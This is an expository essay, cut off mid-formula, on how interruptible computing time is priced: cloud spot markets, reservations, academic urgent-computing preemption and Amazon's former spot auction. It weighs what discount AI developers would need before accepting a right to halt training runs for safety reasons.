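# Pricing and incentives for interruptible compute in AI training contracts

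## How computing time is sold with and without a right to interrupt

Interruptible computing is computer time sold on the condition that someone other than the customer may stop the customer's job before it finishes. A job run on these terms is an interruptible job. Supercomputer centres and cloud companies have sold time this way for years, and the cloud companies usually charge much less for it than for time they do not plan to take back. The usual reason for stopping an interruptible job is preemption, in which the provider halts it so that another job can use the machine.

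Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of computing time, so a discount on that time could be worth a lot to the developer. Suppose a provider offered a discount in exchange for the right to halt the training run if continuing it looked dangerous. Roughly, the developer would agree if the discount were larger than the loss it expected from being stopped. The smallest discount that meets this condition is the break-even discount. The expected loss depends on how a training run works and on who pays for the machines while they sit idle.

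### Training runs and checkpoints

A language model contains a very large set of numbers called parameters, and a training run sets their values. At each step, the computer measures the model's prediction errors on a batch of text, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce them (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters slightly before taking the next batch. The work runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. According to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the speed of such runs, large-scale pretraining often takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs.

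The GPUs in a training run have to keep pace with one another. Engineers split the model across many GPUs because it does not fit on one, and they run several copies of it side by side on different batches. At the end of each step the copies pool their gradients, and no copy can start the next step until the pooling is done. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that in an ordinary synchronous run at Meta's scale, every GPU must be healthy at the same time, and if one fails, all of them restart from the last saved state. In Meta's network, signals between GPUs in different data centre buildings also take 30 times as long as signals within one rack. A developer that loses some of its machines therefore can't simply replace them with whatever is free elsewhere.

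The saved state, called a checkpoint, holds the parameters and the optimizer state, which is the record of earlier gradients that the update rule needs. A usable checkpoint also records how far the run has got through its data. The developer can then resume the run where it left off, provided they can find machines to load the checkpoint onto. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, WeChat-YATT, that tries to save an extra checkpoint when its operator needs the training machines back for online services. The system can then resume training on a cluster with a different number of GPUs.

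Developers are used to training runs stopping. Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Any developer working at that scale already has the software and staff to restart a run, so a right to interrupt that led only to short stops would add little burden. The cost of a long stop is harder to estimate.

### Lost work and delay cost

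An interruption harms a developer in two ways. One is lost work, the computation done since the last checkpoint, which the developer has to repeat. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example based on the Llama 3 run. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure loses 15 minutes of work on average, which on 16,384 GPUs is 4,096 GPU-hours. The paper estimates the waste over all 419 failures at up to $15 million at public cloud prices, which is about $36,000 per failure. Saving more often reduces the loss but slows the run. A warning before the stop also helps, because the developer can save one last checkpoint.

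The other is delay cost, which is what the developer loses, apart from the computing bill, because its model is finished later. A developer might expect its new model to earn $20 million a week until a successor replaces it on a fixed date. A two-week halt would then cost it $40 million by shortening the selling period, even if no training work is lost. These figures are invented, and the true loss could be much lower or higher. Much of the income is only postponed if the successor also slips by two weeks, but the loss may exceed the missing weeks' income if a competitor gets to market first.

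The checkpoint interval limits the cost of lost work however long the stop lasts, while the cost of delay keeps rising until training resumes. With the numbers above, the cost of delay exceeds the cost of lost work in under 20 minutes.

### Five ways of getting machines

A stop may also leave someone paying for idle chips, depending on how the developer obtained them. The main arrangements divide the risks as follows.

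| Arrangement | Price | Who may stop the job | Who bears the cost of idle machines | Who bears the risk of missing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand | List price | Customer | Provider | Customer |
| Spot | Far below list price | Provider or customer | Provider | Customer |
| Reservation | List price, or less with a longer commitment | Customer | Customer | Mostly the provider, once it has accepted the booking |
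| Take-or-pay | Negotiated, often for years | Customer, who goes on paying | Customer | Both: the provider earns nothing and the customer waits |
| Owned machines | Purchase and running costs | Owner | Owner | Owner |

The on-demand price is the list price for time that the provider does not plan to take back and the customer can give up at any moment. The customer never pays for a machine it isn't using, but it isn't guaranteed one either. AWS's *Spot Instances*, a page in Amazon's cloud user guide, notes that a customer who requests an on-demand machine when none is free gets an "insufficient capacity error". The lack of a guarantee is a serious weakness for a job that needs thousands of neighbouring GPUs at once.

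A spot instance is a rented machine that the provider sells below the on-demand price and may reclaim at short notice. AWS gives two minutes' warning and advertises savings of up to 90%, with an average interruption frequency historically below 5% (*Amazon EC2 Spot Instances*). Google Cloud offers discounts of up to 91% and reserves the right to preempt instances at any time. An average over every region and machine type may be a poor guide for a training run, though. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on faster checkpointing, cites a cluster of 64 spot instances that had 127 training failures in 24 hours. In a synchronous run, losing any one machine stops them all, so the job can be interrupted often even if each machine is rarely reclaimed.

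Google also sells an option called flex-start, at up to 53% off. The customer waits until capacity is free and then keeps it for up to seven days without preemption. Interruptible capacity is discounted by up to 91%. Both discounts are maximums and vary by machine, so they allow only a rough comparison. Still, the comparison suggests that customers can get a good part of the saving by being flexible about when a job starts, without accepting interruptions once it is running.

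A reservation is capacity set aside for one customer for a fixed period, and the customer bears the cost of any that sits idle. In an example from AWS's *Capacity Reservation pricing and billing*, a customer reserves 20 machines and runs 15, and AWS charges for all 20. AWS also sells reservations of GPUs for days or weeks at a time, which AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* presents as a way to get "uninterrupted access" for training. The customer cannot cancel and, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, pays the whole price up front. Google lists fault-tolerant distributed training as a use for spot machines, but it recommends reservations for pre-training foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build their products on.

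In November 2025 AWS began to let the holder of a reservation lend idle machines to other teams in the same organisation and take them back with two minutes' warning, without giving the borrowers a discount. AWS's *Optimize unused capacity with Amazon EC2 interruptible capacity reservations* works through the billing for a trading team that lends 60 machines to a data analytics team. If the analysts use 30, they pay the full on-demand rate for those 30, and the traders pay only for the 30 still idle. The analysts get access to machines that would otherwise have been closed to them, while the traders get the saving. Both teams belong to one company, so the split may not matter much to either, but the example shows that a right to interrupt does not inherently come with a lower price.

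Large developers often rent on take-or-pay terms, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it is used. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, gets most of its revenue from committed contracts, and its *2025 Annual Report* puts their average length at about five years. The customer bears the risk of idle capacity for that whole period. Undelivered capacity hurts the provider as well as the customer. CoreWeave counted $66.8 billion of future revenue under such contracts at the end of 2025, but that revenue depends on delivering the capacity and keeping the service available. The company had announced in November that an outside data centre provider was running late. A legal overview of GPU rental on Mondaq lists delivery risk among the points the parties negotiate, along with early termination fees and the customer's right to step in.

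Take-or-pay contracts also matter to lenders. CoreWeave borrows to buy its equipment, and the loans are supported by its customers' promises to pay. A clause that let a developer stop paying whenever someone halted its training run would weaken those promises, and the lenders would probably want something in exchange.

Finally, a developer may own its machines. Salpekar and colleagues work on what they call Meta's private cloud, where one of their measures is to keep a few GPUs in reserve to replace any that fail. Meta pays for those spares while they sit idle. Such a developer has no outside provider to offer it a discount, so it can't get the bargain described at the start of this section unless someone else offers it.

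### Capacity interruptions and safety interruptions

The rights to interrupt in these products all exist to free a machine for another use. This kind of stop is a capacity interruption. A safety interruption is a stop made because someone thinks continuing the training run is dangerous. Both leave the developer with a checkpoint and a halted job, but they differ in most of the factors that affect the price.

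Safety interruptions differ from capacity interruptions in how much notice the customer gets and, even more, in how long they last. A provider that wants a machine for another customer can generally wait a couple of minutes, which may be enough time to save the work. A safety interruption could come with days of notice, if a scheduled test revealed a worrying ability, or with none, if the model were already doing harm. A capacity interruption ends for the customer as soon as it finds other machines, while a safety interruption lasts until someone establishes that the run can safely continue, and no one can set that date in a contract beforehand. Most of the developer's loss from a safety interruption would therefore be delay cost, which has no upper limit.

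After a capacity interruption, the developer can also move the job elsewhere. AWS encourages this by advising its spot customers to be ready to use as many types of machine and as many locations as they can. After a safety interruption, a move to another provider would defeat the purpose. The techniques that limit the disruption from capacity interruptions also make such a move easier, because a developer can take a checkpoint that loads onto a cluster of a different size to a competitor of the provider that stopped the job. A right to switch off one provider's machines is therefore not enough, and a safety clause would need to bind the developer and cover the model wherever it runs.

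Partial stops could also help a provider short of capacity, but they would not help with safety. Salpekar and colleagues built a system that arranges GPUs in groups of several thousand, so that when one group fails the others carry on training. They report that on about 100,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. They designed it for broken hardware, but in principle a provider could take back one group in the same way and leave the rest running. That would not make a dangerous run safe, because the run would continue on the remaining machines.

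The largest difference is who gains, which determines where the money for a discount comes from. A provider might keep a machine ready for a customer who needs it for 10 hours in every 100, at unpredictable times, and pays $10 an hour. The provider earns $100 if the machine sits idle for the other 90 hours, and $370 if it sells those hours at $3 each to someone who accepts interruption. The second customer gets 70% off, and the provider is still $270 better off, less the cost of electricity. The discount makes sense only because the first customer pays full price when they need the machine back.

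In a safety interruption no such customer exists. The stop mostly protects members of the public, who are not party to the contract and pay nothing into it. A two-week halt of 16,384 GPUs leaves about 5.5 million GPU-hours unused, worth some $48 million at the cloud prices behind the estimate by Bhardwaj and colleagues. A multi-year customer would presumably pay a lower rate, and the machines need not stay idle throughout. CoreWeave says that its customers can shift capacity between training and inference (running finished models for users), and a provider might find a short-term tenant. But the provider could hardly count on finding one when setting the discount, because it would not know when the halt would come or how long it would last.

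So the money for a safety discount would have to come from someone who values the halt itself. There is precedent for one company paying for idle machines on another's behalf. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) describes an agreement that obliges Nvidia, until 2032, to buy the capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused. But Nvidia has commercial reasons for this, since it makes the GPUs that CoreWeave rents out and owns shares in the company, while the backer of a safety interruption would be paying for machines to do nothing.

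## Urgent computing on academic supercomputers

Some academic supercomputer centres already stop people's jobs to make room for urgent computing, which means running models whose results are useless if they arrive late. A tornado forecast has to reach residents before the tornado, and a model of gas leaking from a ruptured railcar has to finish in time to guide the evacuation. Beckman, Beschastnikh and colleagues explain in *Building an Infrastructure for Urgent Computing* that such jobs can't wait in a queue, but the scientific community can't afford to keep machines worth millions of dollars idle until a storm arrives. The centre therefore has to take machines from people who are already using them.

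This is still a capacity interruption, since the centre wants the machine for another job. But the benefit goes to the public, as in a safety interruption, and the owner of the stopped job gets nothing from it. The centres had to work out what to offer the owner in return.

### SPRUCE on the TeraGrid

A researcher's job normally waits in a supercomputer's queue for an unknown time until enough processors are free. By 2007, Beckman's group at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago had built SPRUCE (Special PRiority and Urgent Computing Environment), which let emergency jobs jump the queue. It was running at five centres on the TeraGrid, a network of American research supercomputers.

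To run urgent jobs, a team of scientists needed a right-of-way token, a 16-character code that administrators gave them in advance. The idea came from the cards that let staff at hospitals, fire departments and 911 centres make priority phone calls when a disaster has jammed the lines. Each token worked only on certain machines, up to a certain level of urgency and until a certain date. In *SPRUCE*, Beckman, Nadella and colleagues expected a typical token to allow urgent jobs for 4 to 24 hours after someone activated it.

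In an emergency, a signal such as a tsunami buoy's alarm or a phone call alerts a senior scientist on the team, who decides whether the situation meets the rules for using the token. If it does, the scientist enters the token's code on a website and lists the colleagues who may submit urgent jobs. One of them then submits the forecast as usual but marks it as important (yellow), high (orange) or critical (red) urgency. Before the job enters the queue, the centre's software checks with the SPRUCE server that an active token covers that person, machine and urgency level. The server logs every request, including those it refuses, and administrators can revoke a token if its holder misuses it.

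SPRUCE left each centre to decide what the three levels meant in practice. Beckman and colleagues describe four possible responses:

- The centre can make the urgent job next to run. Running jobs finish normally, and the urgent job starts when enough of them have ended, which may take hours or days.
- It can suspend the running jobs in memory and start the urgent one almost at once. The suspended jobs can resume afterwards, although some will fail because their network connections have timed out, and a crash destroys the suspended and the urgent job alike.
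- It can force the running jobs to save a checkpoint and then stop. They can restart later, even on other machines, but on a system with a lot of memory the save may take 30 minutes or more.
- It can kill the running jobs. The urgent job often starts within several minutes, and the owners lose everything their programs haven't saved.

Beckman and colleagues recommended "next to run" to every centre because it disturbs ordinary users least, but it depends on ordinary jobs ending soon. On a machine filled by a training run with three months to go, an urgent job would wait three months. It would be useless for a safety interruption, because the run would finish before anyone stopped it. Older supercomputers routinely suspended jobs, which seems a natural compromise, but almost all modern ones had lost the ability. A centre that wanted machines quickly might therefore have to kill jobs.

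### The 10% discount at Chicago and Argonne

The University of Chicago and Argonne had one machine on which critical jobs could kill others. Yellow jobs moved up the queue, orange jobs ran next, and red jobs could preempt running jobs. To persuade researchers to use the machine, the centre charged them 90% of the standard rate, whether or not it killed their jobs. A scheduling program chose which jobs to kill based on how long each had run, how many nodes (separate computers within the machine) it used, and how many jobs each user had.

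Suppose a researcher has a job that takes 20 hours on this machine, and there is a one-in-five chance that an urgent job will kill it once. The discount saves 2 hours' worth of charges. If the program saves checkpoints often enough to limit the loss to 2 hours, the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 hours, and the researcher comes out 1.6 hours ahead. Without checkpoints, a kill at a random moment costs 10 hours on average. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours, which cancels the saving. In general:

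break-even discount = (chance of a kill × hours lost per kill) ÷ length of the job

This gives 2% for the job with checkpoints and 10% for the job without them. With checkpoints, the researcher would break even at a 10% discount only if the job were certain to be killed.

The one-in-five chance is invented, and users probably found the real chance hard to judge. In May and June 2007, a weather project called LEAD used the Chicago and Argonne machines for storm forecasts. Its software read the National Weather Service's advisories and automatically activated a token when it found a warning. Beckman and colleagues don't report how many running jobs these forecasts killed. But LEAD had a limited number of tokens, so the centre could in principle have told users the most interruptions to expect in a season. *Implementations of Urgent Computing on Production HPC Systems* (Choi, Yoshimoto and colleagues,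 2012) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center also processed data from real disasters on machines in everyday use and tried to limit the harm to other jobs.

The calculation leaves out the time spent waiting. The saved charges can pay for repeating the lost work, but they don't shorten the wait to run it again. A killed job normally goes to the back of the queue, and its owner may wait days to get back on the machine. If the wait is three days, a one-in-five chance of a kill adds an expected delay of more than 14 hours.

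### Refunds, extra time and coupons

Beckman and colleagues suggested other ways to compensate the owner of a killed job. The centre could refund the hours, add some extra time and give the job higher priority when it returns to the queue.

At the odds in the example, the centre would give up no more hours by refunding lost work than it does through the discount. The discount gives up 2 hours on every job. A refund would return an average of 2 hours per job if nobody saved checkpoints and 0.4 hours if everybody did, and only to people who had lost work. But a full refund gives researchers less reason to save checkpoints, because the centre bears the loss if they don't. A discount encourages checkpoints, because everyone gets the same percentage off and those who lose less work keep more of the benefit. Beckman and colleagues thought that users whose programs lose only an hour or two in a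 crash deserved a reward, and they proposed special queues in which such users would accept interruption for a lower rate.

One form of compensation being considered for the delay was a coupon that would let the owner of a killed job go to the head of the queue. It would be good for one job of about the same size and length as the killed one. The owner would then wait only as long as the urgent job took. In the example, that might cut a three-day wait to a few hours. The burden would fall on the other people in the queue, who would each wait a little longer, rather than on the centre. An AI training contract could give interrupted jobs similar priority to resume, but this would not limit the delay in the same way, because a safety interruption doesn't end when some other job finishes.

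None of this gives the centre a reason to take part. Funding agencies judged American centres on how fully they used their machines and how much computing they delivered per dollar. Urgent jobs and the practice runs that keep emergency models ready worsen both figures. Each token also commits the administrators to let someone else decide when to stop other users' jobs. Beckman and colleagues concluded that centres would need rewards of their own, and that funders would need to measure something besides computing per dollar.

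### Later discounts

Later schemes offered larger discounts, but they let ordinary higher-priority jobs, not just emergency ones, interrupt the discounted work. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, discounted interruptible jobs by 25% on its Blue Waters machine. *High Throughput Computing*, a training page from the San Diego centre (SDSC), describes a 20% discount on its Expanse machine. Interruptible jobs are free at the University of Pittsburgh, according to Pitt CRC's *Preemptible Partitions*.

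| Scheme | Discount | Who may interrupt | Protection for the job | After an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago/Argonne, 2007 | 10% | Critical urgent jobs | The scheduler weighs how long it has run | The job dies |
| Blue Waters, until December 2019 | 25% | Higher-priority jobs | First hour | The job dies |
| Expanse | 20% | Higher-priority jobs | None | The job dies |
| Pittsburgh | 100% | Any regular job, or one from a group that paid for the hardware | 30 seconds' warning | The job returns to the queue and starts again |

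A researcher running the 20-hour job without checkpoints breaks even at a 20% chance of a kill at Chicago, 40% on Expanse and 50% on Blue Waters. The Expanse and Blue Waters discounts are still far below commercial spot discounts, which reach 91%. SDSC calls its interruptible queues non-refundable, which presumably means a user whose job is killed halfway still pays for the first half.

Blue Waters had the most elaborate terms. NCSA excluded jobs on more than 1,024 ordinary nodes or 512 nodes with GPUs. Users could also name a minimum running time, after which their job became interruptible. Such a job had to run for at least four hours to earn the discount, but it usually started sooner. Until March 2017, a job that NCSA interrupted received a second 25% discount, which otherwise went to users who had estimated their running time accurately. Part of the compensation therefore came in advance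 and part only after an interruption, for a combined discount of about 44%.

A safety clause could copy the two-part payment but not the size cap or the guaranteed first hour. A large training run would exceed the cap, and the guarantee would protect a dangerous run when someone might need to stop it. NCSA could accept both limits because it only needed some machines back, and it didn't much matter which.

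In Pittsburgh, the researcher risks time rather than charges. The 30-second warning allows only a quick save, and a requeued job starts over unless its program can find and load a checkpoint. Pitt CRC warns that a long job without checkpoints may never finish. If interruptions came at random, once every 10 hours on average, a 20-hour job without checkpoints would have a 14% chance of finishing on any one attempt. It would need about 64 hours of running time on average, including failed attempts.

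Some centres reward interruptible jobs with something other than a lower price. Pitt CRC exempts them from its limits on how many processors and GPUs one research group may occupy. NC State limits uninterruptible jobs to two hours on machines that belong to its partners, but lets interruptible jobs run much longer. At the University of Utah, visitors may use other groups' idle machines until the owners want them back. The university's computing centre, CHPC, publishes how heavily the owners used each machine over the previous two weeks, according to its page *slurm job preemption*, so visitors can estimate how likely their jobs are to be killed. Nobody has a comparable record for safety interruptions of AI training runs, so a developer would have to guess how likely they are.

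It is hard to say how well any of these offers worked. NCSA, SDSC and Pitt CRC set out their terms without saying how many researchers accept them or how often jobs get interrupted, and Beckman and colleagues don't say whether the 10% discount attracted anyone to the Chicago machine. NCSA withdrew every discount on Blue Waters, including the one for interruptible jobs, on 20 December 2019 and doesn't explain why. Withdrawing them all suggests a change in how NCSA ran the whole machine, so it is weak evidence that interruptible jobs in particular had failed.

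### How much work preemption destroys

Once a centre decides to interrupt jobs, it must choose whose to stop. Leong's 2016 dissertation, *A Robust, Reliable and Energy-aware Urgent Computing Framework for Ensembles of Forecasts*, describes two methods for estimating the cost of stopping jobs. Its test machines included SuperMUC, a public supercomputer at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany.

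The "least cost" method tries to destroy as little finished work as possible. It measures the work each job would lose by the nodes it uses and the time it has already run, then adds jobs to a list, starting with those that would lose the least, until they free enough nodes. If the list frees more than the urgent job needs, the method removes the jobs that would lose the most, as long as the rest still free enough nodes. It then makes a second list that starts with the newest jobs and uses whichever list would destroy less work. Leong chose this method to represent policymakers, who want to keep the cost down. The "least disruptive" method represents the centres, who want to annoy as few users as possible. It looks for one job that frees exactly the right number of nodes, then for the smallest single job that frees more, and combines several jobs only if it has to.

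The two methods can select very different jobs to stop. Suppose an urgent forecast needs 100 nodes. One researcher has used 100 nodes for 20 hours, another has used 60 nodes for 2 hours, and a third has used 40 nodes for 1 hour. The least cost method stops the two small jobs and destroys 160 node-hours of work. The least disruptive method stops the large job and destroys 2,000 node-hours, but it affects only one user. Both methods ignore checkpoints, so they overstate the work lost by users who save them, and neither counts the delay. A safety interruption doesn't involve this choice, because only stopping the dangerous job achieves its purpose.

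Leong also gives a test for whether an urgent forecast is worth running:

C<sub>c</sub> ≤ (1 − α) C<sub>e</sub>

Here C<sub>c</sub> is the cost of the computing, C<sub>e</sub> is the loss the disaster would cause if nobody acted, and α is the share of that loss that remains after people act on the forecast. Leong puts the loss from Germany's 2013 flood at €15 billion. A forecast that avoided one ten-thousandth of that loss would have justified €1.5 million of computing. But many warnings are false alarms, and if only one in 100 preceded such a flood, the figure would fall to €15,000 per forecast. The left-hand side should also include the cost of the jobs that the centre kills, which Leong left out of the method for choosing machines and listed as future work.

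Maheshwari, Borch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating HPC Scheduling Strategies for Urgent Workloads*, measured both the work that preemption destroys and the time it saves. They had the use of a new cluster at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 20 ordinary nodes, shortly before it went into service. A script posing as 20 users submitted jobs at random intervals, and in most trials 5 to 10% of the jobs were urgent. The jobs occupied their nodes but did almost no computing, so that any differences came from the scheduling rules. The group tried nine set-ups, including these five:

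| Set-up | Average wait, urgent jobs (minutes) | Average wait, normal jobs (minutes) | Work destroyed (node-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No urgent jobs | – | 152.6 | – |
| Urgent jobs go first but can't preempt | 4.5 | 206.8 | 0 |
| Urgent jobs preempt | 1.5 | 198.2 | 257.7 |
| Urgent jobs preempt, all jobs finish early | 0.2 | 83.6 | 66.1 |
| Urgent jobs preempt, all jobs use most of their time | 48.9 | 559.4 | 78.1 |

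In the second and third set-ups, preemption cut the average urgent wait by three minutes and destroyed about 258 node-minutes of work, equal to 13 minutes on all 20 nodes. Each of the 20 users submitted 20 jobs, so probably between 20 and 40 were urgent, and preemption saved them one to two hours of waiting in total. Other users therefore lost roughly two to four node-minutes of work for every minute saved. This estimate is loose because the jobs in the two trials differed at random. The experiment also had no checkpoints, which would have reduced the amount of work lost.

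Putting urgent jobs first in the queue without preempting running ones worked almost as well as preemption in this experiment, mainly because the jobs were so short. Their requested run times were between 3 and 15 minutes, so some nodes became free every few minutes anyway. The gap would be much wider on a machine full of week-long jobs.

The last set-up shows that a right to preempt can be worth little when too many people have it. Urgent jobs filled the cluster for the first 150 minutes and could not preempt each other, so they waited 49 minutes on average.

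Maheshwari and colleagues recommend preemption for urgent jobs that take less than 15 minutes, and higher priority without interrupting other jobs for those that take more than an hour. They would also protect large production jobs from preemption, because stopping one wastes so much. Blue Waters had also excluded large jobs from its discount. An AI training run is much more like these protected jobs than the ones centres willingly interrupt, so the academic schemes are a poor guide to what its owner would accept.

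### Granted time and a public purpose

A public supercomputing centre or its funder usually grants researchers an allocation of hours instead of selling them time, and each job uses up part of it. A 10% discount therefore stretches the allocation by about 11%, and the 25% discount on Blue Waters stretched it by a third. The centre provides the discount as machine time, so it needs no extra cash. A researcher whose job is killed may miss a conference deadline, but usually has no product to launch and no income that depends on when the job finishes, whereas an AI developer has both. Even if 10% was enough to persuade a researcher, it might be far too little for a developer.

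Public funding also settles who pays for an interruption, because the same taxpayers fund the supercomputer and the compensation, and benefit from the forecast. A private cloud company has no equivalent funder for a safety interruption.

The purpose of the interruption probably helped as well. Beckman and colleagues doubted that any user would insist on finishing a black-hole simulation before an emergency hurricane forecast could start. They reported, without citing a survey, that most centres and users supported urgent computing in principle. They expected concerns about favouritism and wanted clear rules on who could use a token and when. For example, a scientist with a token for flood forecasts should not use it to meet a paper deadline.

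Those rules are easier to write for a storm than for an AI model. The National Weather Service publishes its advisories, so anyone whose job was stopped can check that there was a warning. But the case for halting a training run may rest on test results that only the developer and a few evaluators have seen, and the developer may disagree about what they mean.

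## Spot markets at Amazon and Google

The academic centres chose their discounts without a market to test them. Cloud customers spend real money and can buy the same machine with or without the risk of interruption, so their choices are better evidence of how much they would pay to avoid it. Amazon let customers bid for interruptible machines from 2009 to 2017 and has set the prices itself since then. Google entered in 2015 with a fixed discount of about 70%. The customers who would lose most from an interruption don't take the offer, so it doesn't show that a typical customer would accept interruption at 70% off.

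### How the auction worked

On 14 December 2009, Amazon invited customers to bid for machines that its on-demand and reservation customers weren't using. A customer chose a machine type, a region, a number of machines and a maximum hourly price. Amazon published a spot price for each type, and customers who bid more than that price got their machines. According to AWS's *Amazon Web Services Announces Spot Instances for Amazon EC2* (2009), the machines ran until the customer gave them up or the spot price rose above the bid. If Amazon stopped the machines because the price had risen, it didn't charge for the unfinished hour.

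Amazon's spot customers all paid the spot price rather than their own bids. Chelupati and Pary explain in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model*, a post on an Amazon blog, that this price was the highest bid Amazon couldn't fill, and that the lowest bidders lost their machines first. Suppose Amazon had three spare machines, and four customers bid 10, 7, 5 and 3 cents an hour for one machine each. The top three would get machines and pay 3 cents each. If a fifth customer then bid 8 cents, the customer who bid 5 cents would lose their machine and the price would rise to 5 cents. The same would happen if, instead of a fifth bid, an on-demand customer took one of the three machines. So customers could lose a machine either because Amazon needed it or because someone else bid more.

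Bidding also let customers with urgent jobs protect themselves against interruption. They could bid well above the usual price, still pay the usual price most of the time, and keep their machines through small price rises. *The Price is (Not) Right*, a retrospective on the auction by Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues, notes that Amazon published three months of past prices, from which customers could estimate how often a given bid would fail. Machines of the same type with the same bid also stopped at the same moment, which suits a synchronous job such as a training run.

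The customer's program had to be able to stop and restart. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, recommended regular checkpoints in *Expanding the Cloud* (2009), a post on All Things Distributed.

### How Amazon set the price

Amazon attributed the spot price to supply and demand but didn't publish its method. Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, tried to infer it from 64 price histories, which covered eight types of machine in four regions with two operating systems. For each possible bid they calculated its availability, the share of the time during which that bid would have kept a machine running:

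availability of a bid = time with the spot price at or below the bid ÷ total time

Between January and July 2010, availability rose linearly with the bid across a narrow range of prices. The line then bent sharply, usually at an availability above 95%. For Linux machines, this range was nearly the same fraction of the on-demand price for every machine type in California, Ireland and Singapore. Only Virginia had a different range. Customers bidding separately on three continents would be unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance. They also had little reason to bid inside the range, since a slightly higher bid would have protected them almost completely from interruption.

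The group concluded that Amazon usually ignored all bids below a hidden minimum, called a reserve price, and kept changing that minimum at random. A simple formula matched the price changes in most of the histories they fitted it to:

Δ<sub>i</sub> = −0.7 Δ<sub>i−1</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here Δ<sub>i</sub> is the latest price change, Δ<sub>i−1</sub> is the one before it, and ε<sub>i</sub> is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.39 times the width of the range. If the range ran from 40 to 45 cents, a 1-cent rise would be followed, on average, by a fall of 0.7 cents, give or take about 2 cents. The formula redraws any noise that would put the new price outside the range.

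They then simulated auctions using records of real jobs from a research grid and three IBM clouds. Under each of three assumptions about how customers bid, a randomly changing reserve price reproduced the straight line and the bend, but a constant one did not. They also found that use of the IBM clouds followed a weekly cycle, while the spot prices they checked did not.

Across the 64 histories, prices rose above the range only 2% of the time on average, so the group attributed prices during the other 98% mainly to Amazon's algorithm. This is right only if real bids hardly ever moved the price inside the range. That is plausible, because such bids would have pulled the average price above the middle of the range, and in the eight histories the group tested, the average was slightly below the middle. The pattern disappeared in October 2011, days after the paper was first accepted, and prices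 became almost constant.

If the group was right, some customers lost machines that nobody else wanted. Amazon's terms let it stop a job when the spot price rose above the customer's bid. Customers could check that the price had passed their bid, but Amazon could move the price. A safety clause would have the same weakness if whoever had the right to halt a training run also controlled the test that triggered the halt.

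### From bids to prices set by Amazon

Some customers tried to avoid interruption by bidding far more than they expected to pay. Data Center Knowledge's *Price Spikes Impact Amazon Spot Cloud Market* describes a surge in demand that used up the spare machines of one type. A customer had placed several bids at $999.99 an hour, and the spot price jumped to that level. Irwin and colleagues report prices above $1,000 an hour for machines that cost 10 cents an hour on demand. Amazon later capped bids at between four and ten times the on-demand price.

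Irwin and colleagues also think the on-demand market undermined the auction. Customers who could easily switch to an on-demand machine had no reason to pay more than its price, so they would bid about that much whatever the job was worth. If everyone did this, the spot price would climb towards the on-demand price and new bids would interrupt jobs more often. Customers would then pay more for a machine that did less useful work.

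In November 2017 Amazon made bids optional, as AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot introduces new pricing model* (2017) announced. Chelupati and Pary say the new prices change over days and weeks, with typical savings of 70 to 90%. Customers can still set a maximum price, which defaults to the on-demand price. A high maximum no longer protects them if Amazon needs the machine back, but other customers can't outbid them. Chelupati and Pary report that interruptions became much rarer.

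Bidding was also work for customers, who had thousands of separate Amazon prices to follow. In a 2021 talk at the University of Zurich, Ludwig Dierks argued that even a very small effort to work out a bid can outweigh the provider's gain from an auction if the market has enough independent customers. Auctions haven't disappeared, though. Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances* advertises one that the company started in 2024.

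After the change, customers could no longer reduce their risk of interruption by bidding more, or check an interruption against a published price. According to AWS, Amazon now provides a score that estimates whether a request for spot machines will succeed, but the score doesn't estimate whether the customer will keep them.

For a time, AWS also sold an option between spot and on-demand. *New Amazon EC2 Spot Console Now Supports Spot Fleet and Spot Blocks* (2016) describes machines that customers could book for one to six hours without interruption. Irwin and colleagues add that Amazon always took the machine back at the end. Customers therefore knew exactly when a job would stop and could plan for it. A training contract could similarly set dates on which a run would pause for tests, but nobody could set in advance how long a pause would last if the tests went badly.

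### Google's fixed discount

Google introduced interruptible machines at a fixed price and never held an auction. *Introducing Preemptible VMs* (Nash, 2015) announced a price 70% below the standard one and presented it as an alternative to "gambling on variable market pricing". It gave spare capacity as the reason for the discount. Google could shut a machine down at any time with 30 seconds' notice, and no machine ran for more than 24 hours.

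| | Amazon, 2009–2017 | Google, 2015 | Amazon today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Auction | Fixed | Set by Amazon, changes slowly |
| Saving | Typically 50–90% | About 70% | Up to 90% |
| Why a job stops | Amazon needs the machine, or the price passes the bid | Google needs the machine, or 24 hours have passed | Amazon needs the machine, or the price passes an optional maximum |

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances Pricing* says that prices now follow long-term trends in supply and demand. Amazon gives two minutes' notice before interrupting an instance, compared with the 30 seconds Google gave in 2015. The two companies now advertise almost the same maximum saving.

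In 2015, Google's customers knew the price of interruptible machines but not how often Google interrupted jobs, because Google didn't publish that rate. For *Modeling The Temporally Constrained Preemptions of Transient Cloud VMs*, Kadupitiya, Jadhao and Sharma (2020) started 870 of these machines in four regions between February and April 2019 and recorded how long each one lasted. The machines cost them less than $5,000 in total.

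They found three phases. Google took many machines back within three hours of launch, then very few for most of the day, and then the rest in a rush as the 24-hour limit approached. They modelled this with the formula

F(t) = A (1 − e<sup>−t/τ₁</sup> + e<sup>(t−b)/τ₂</sup>)

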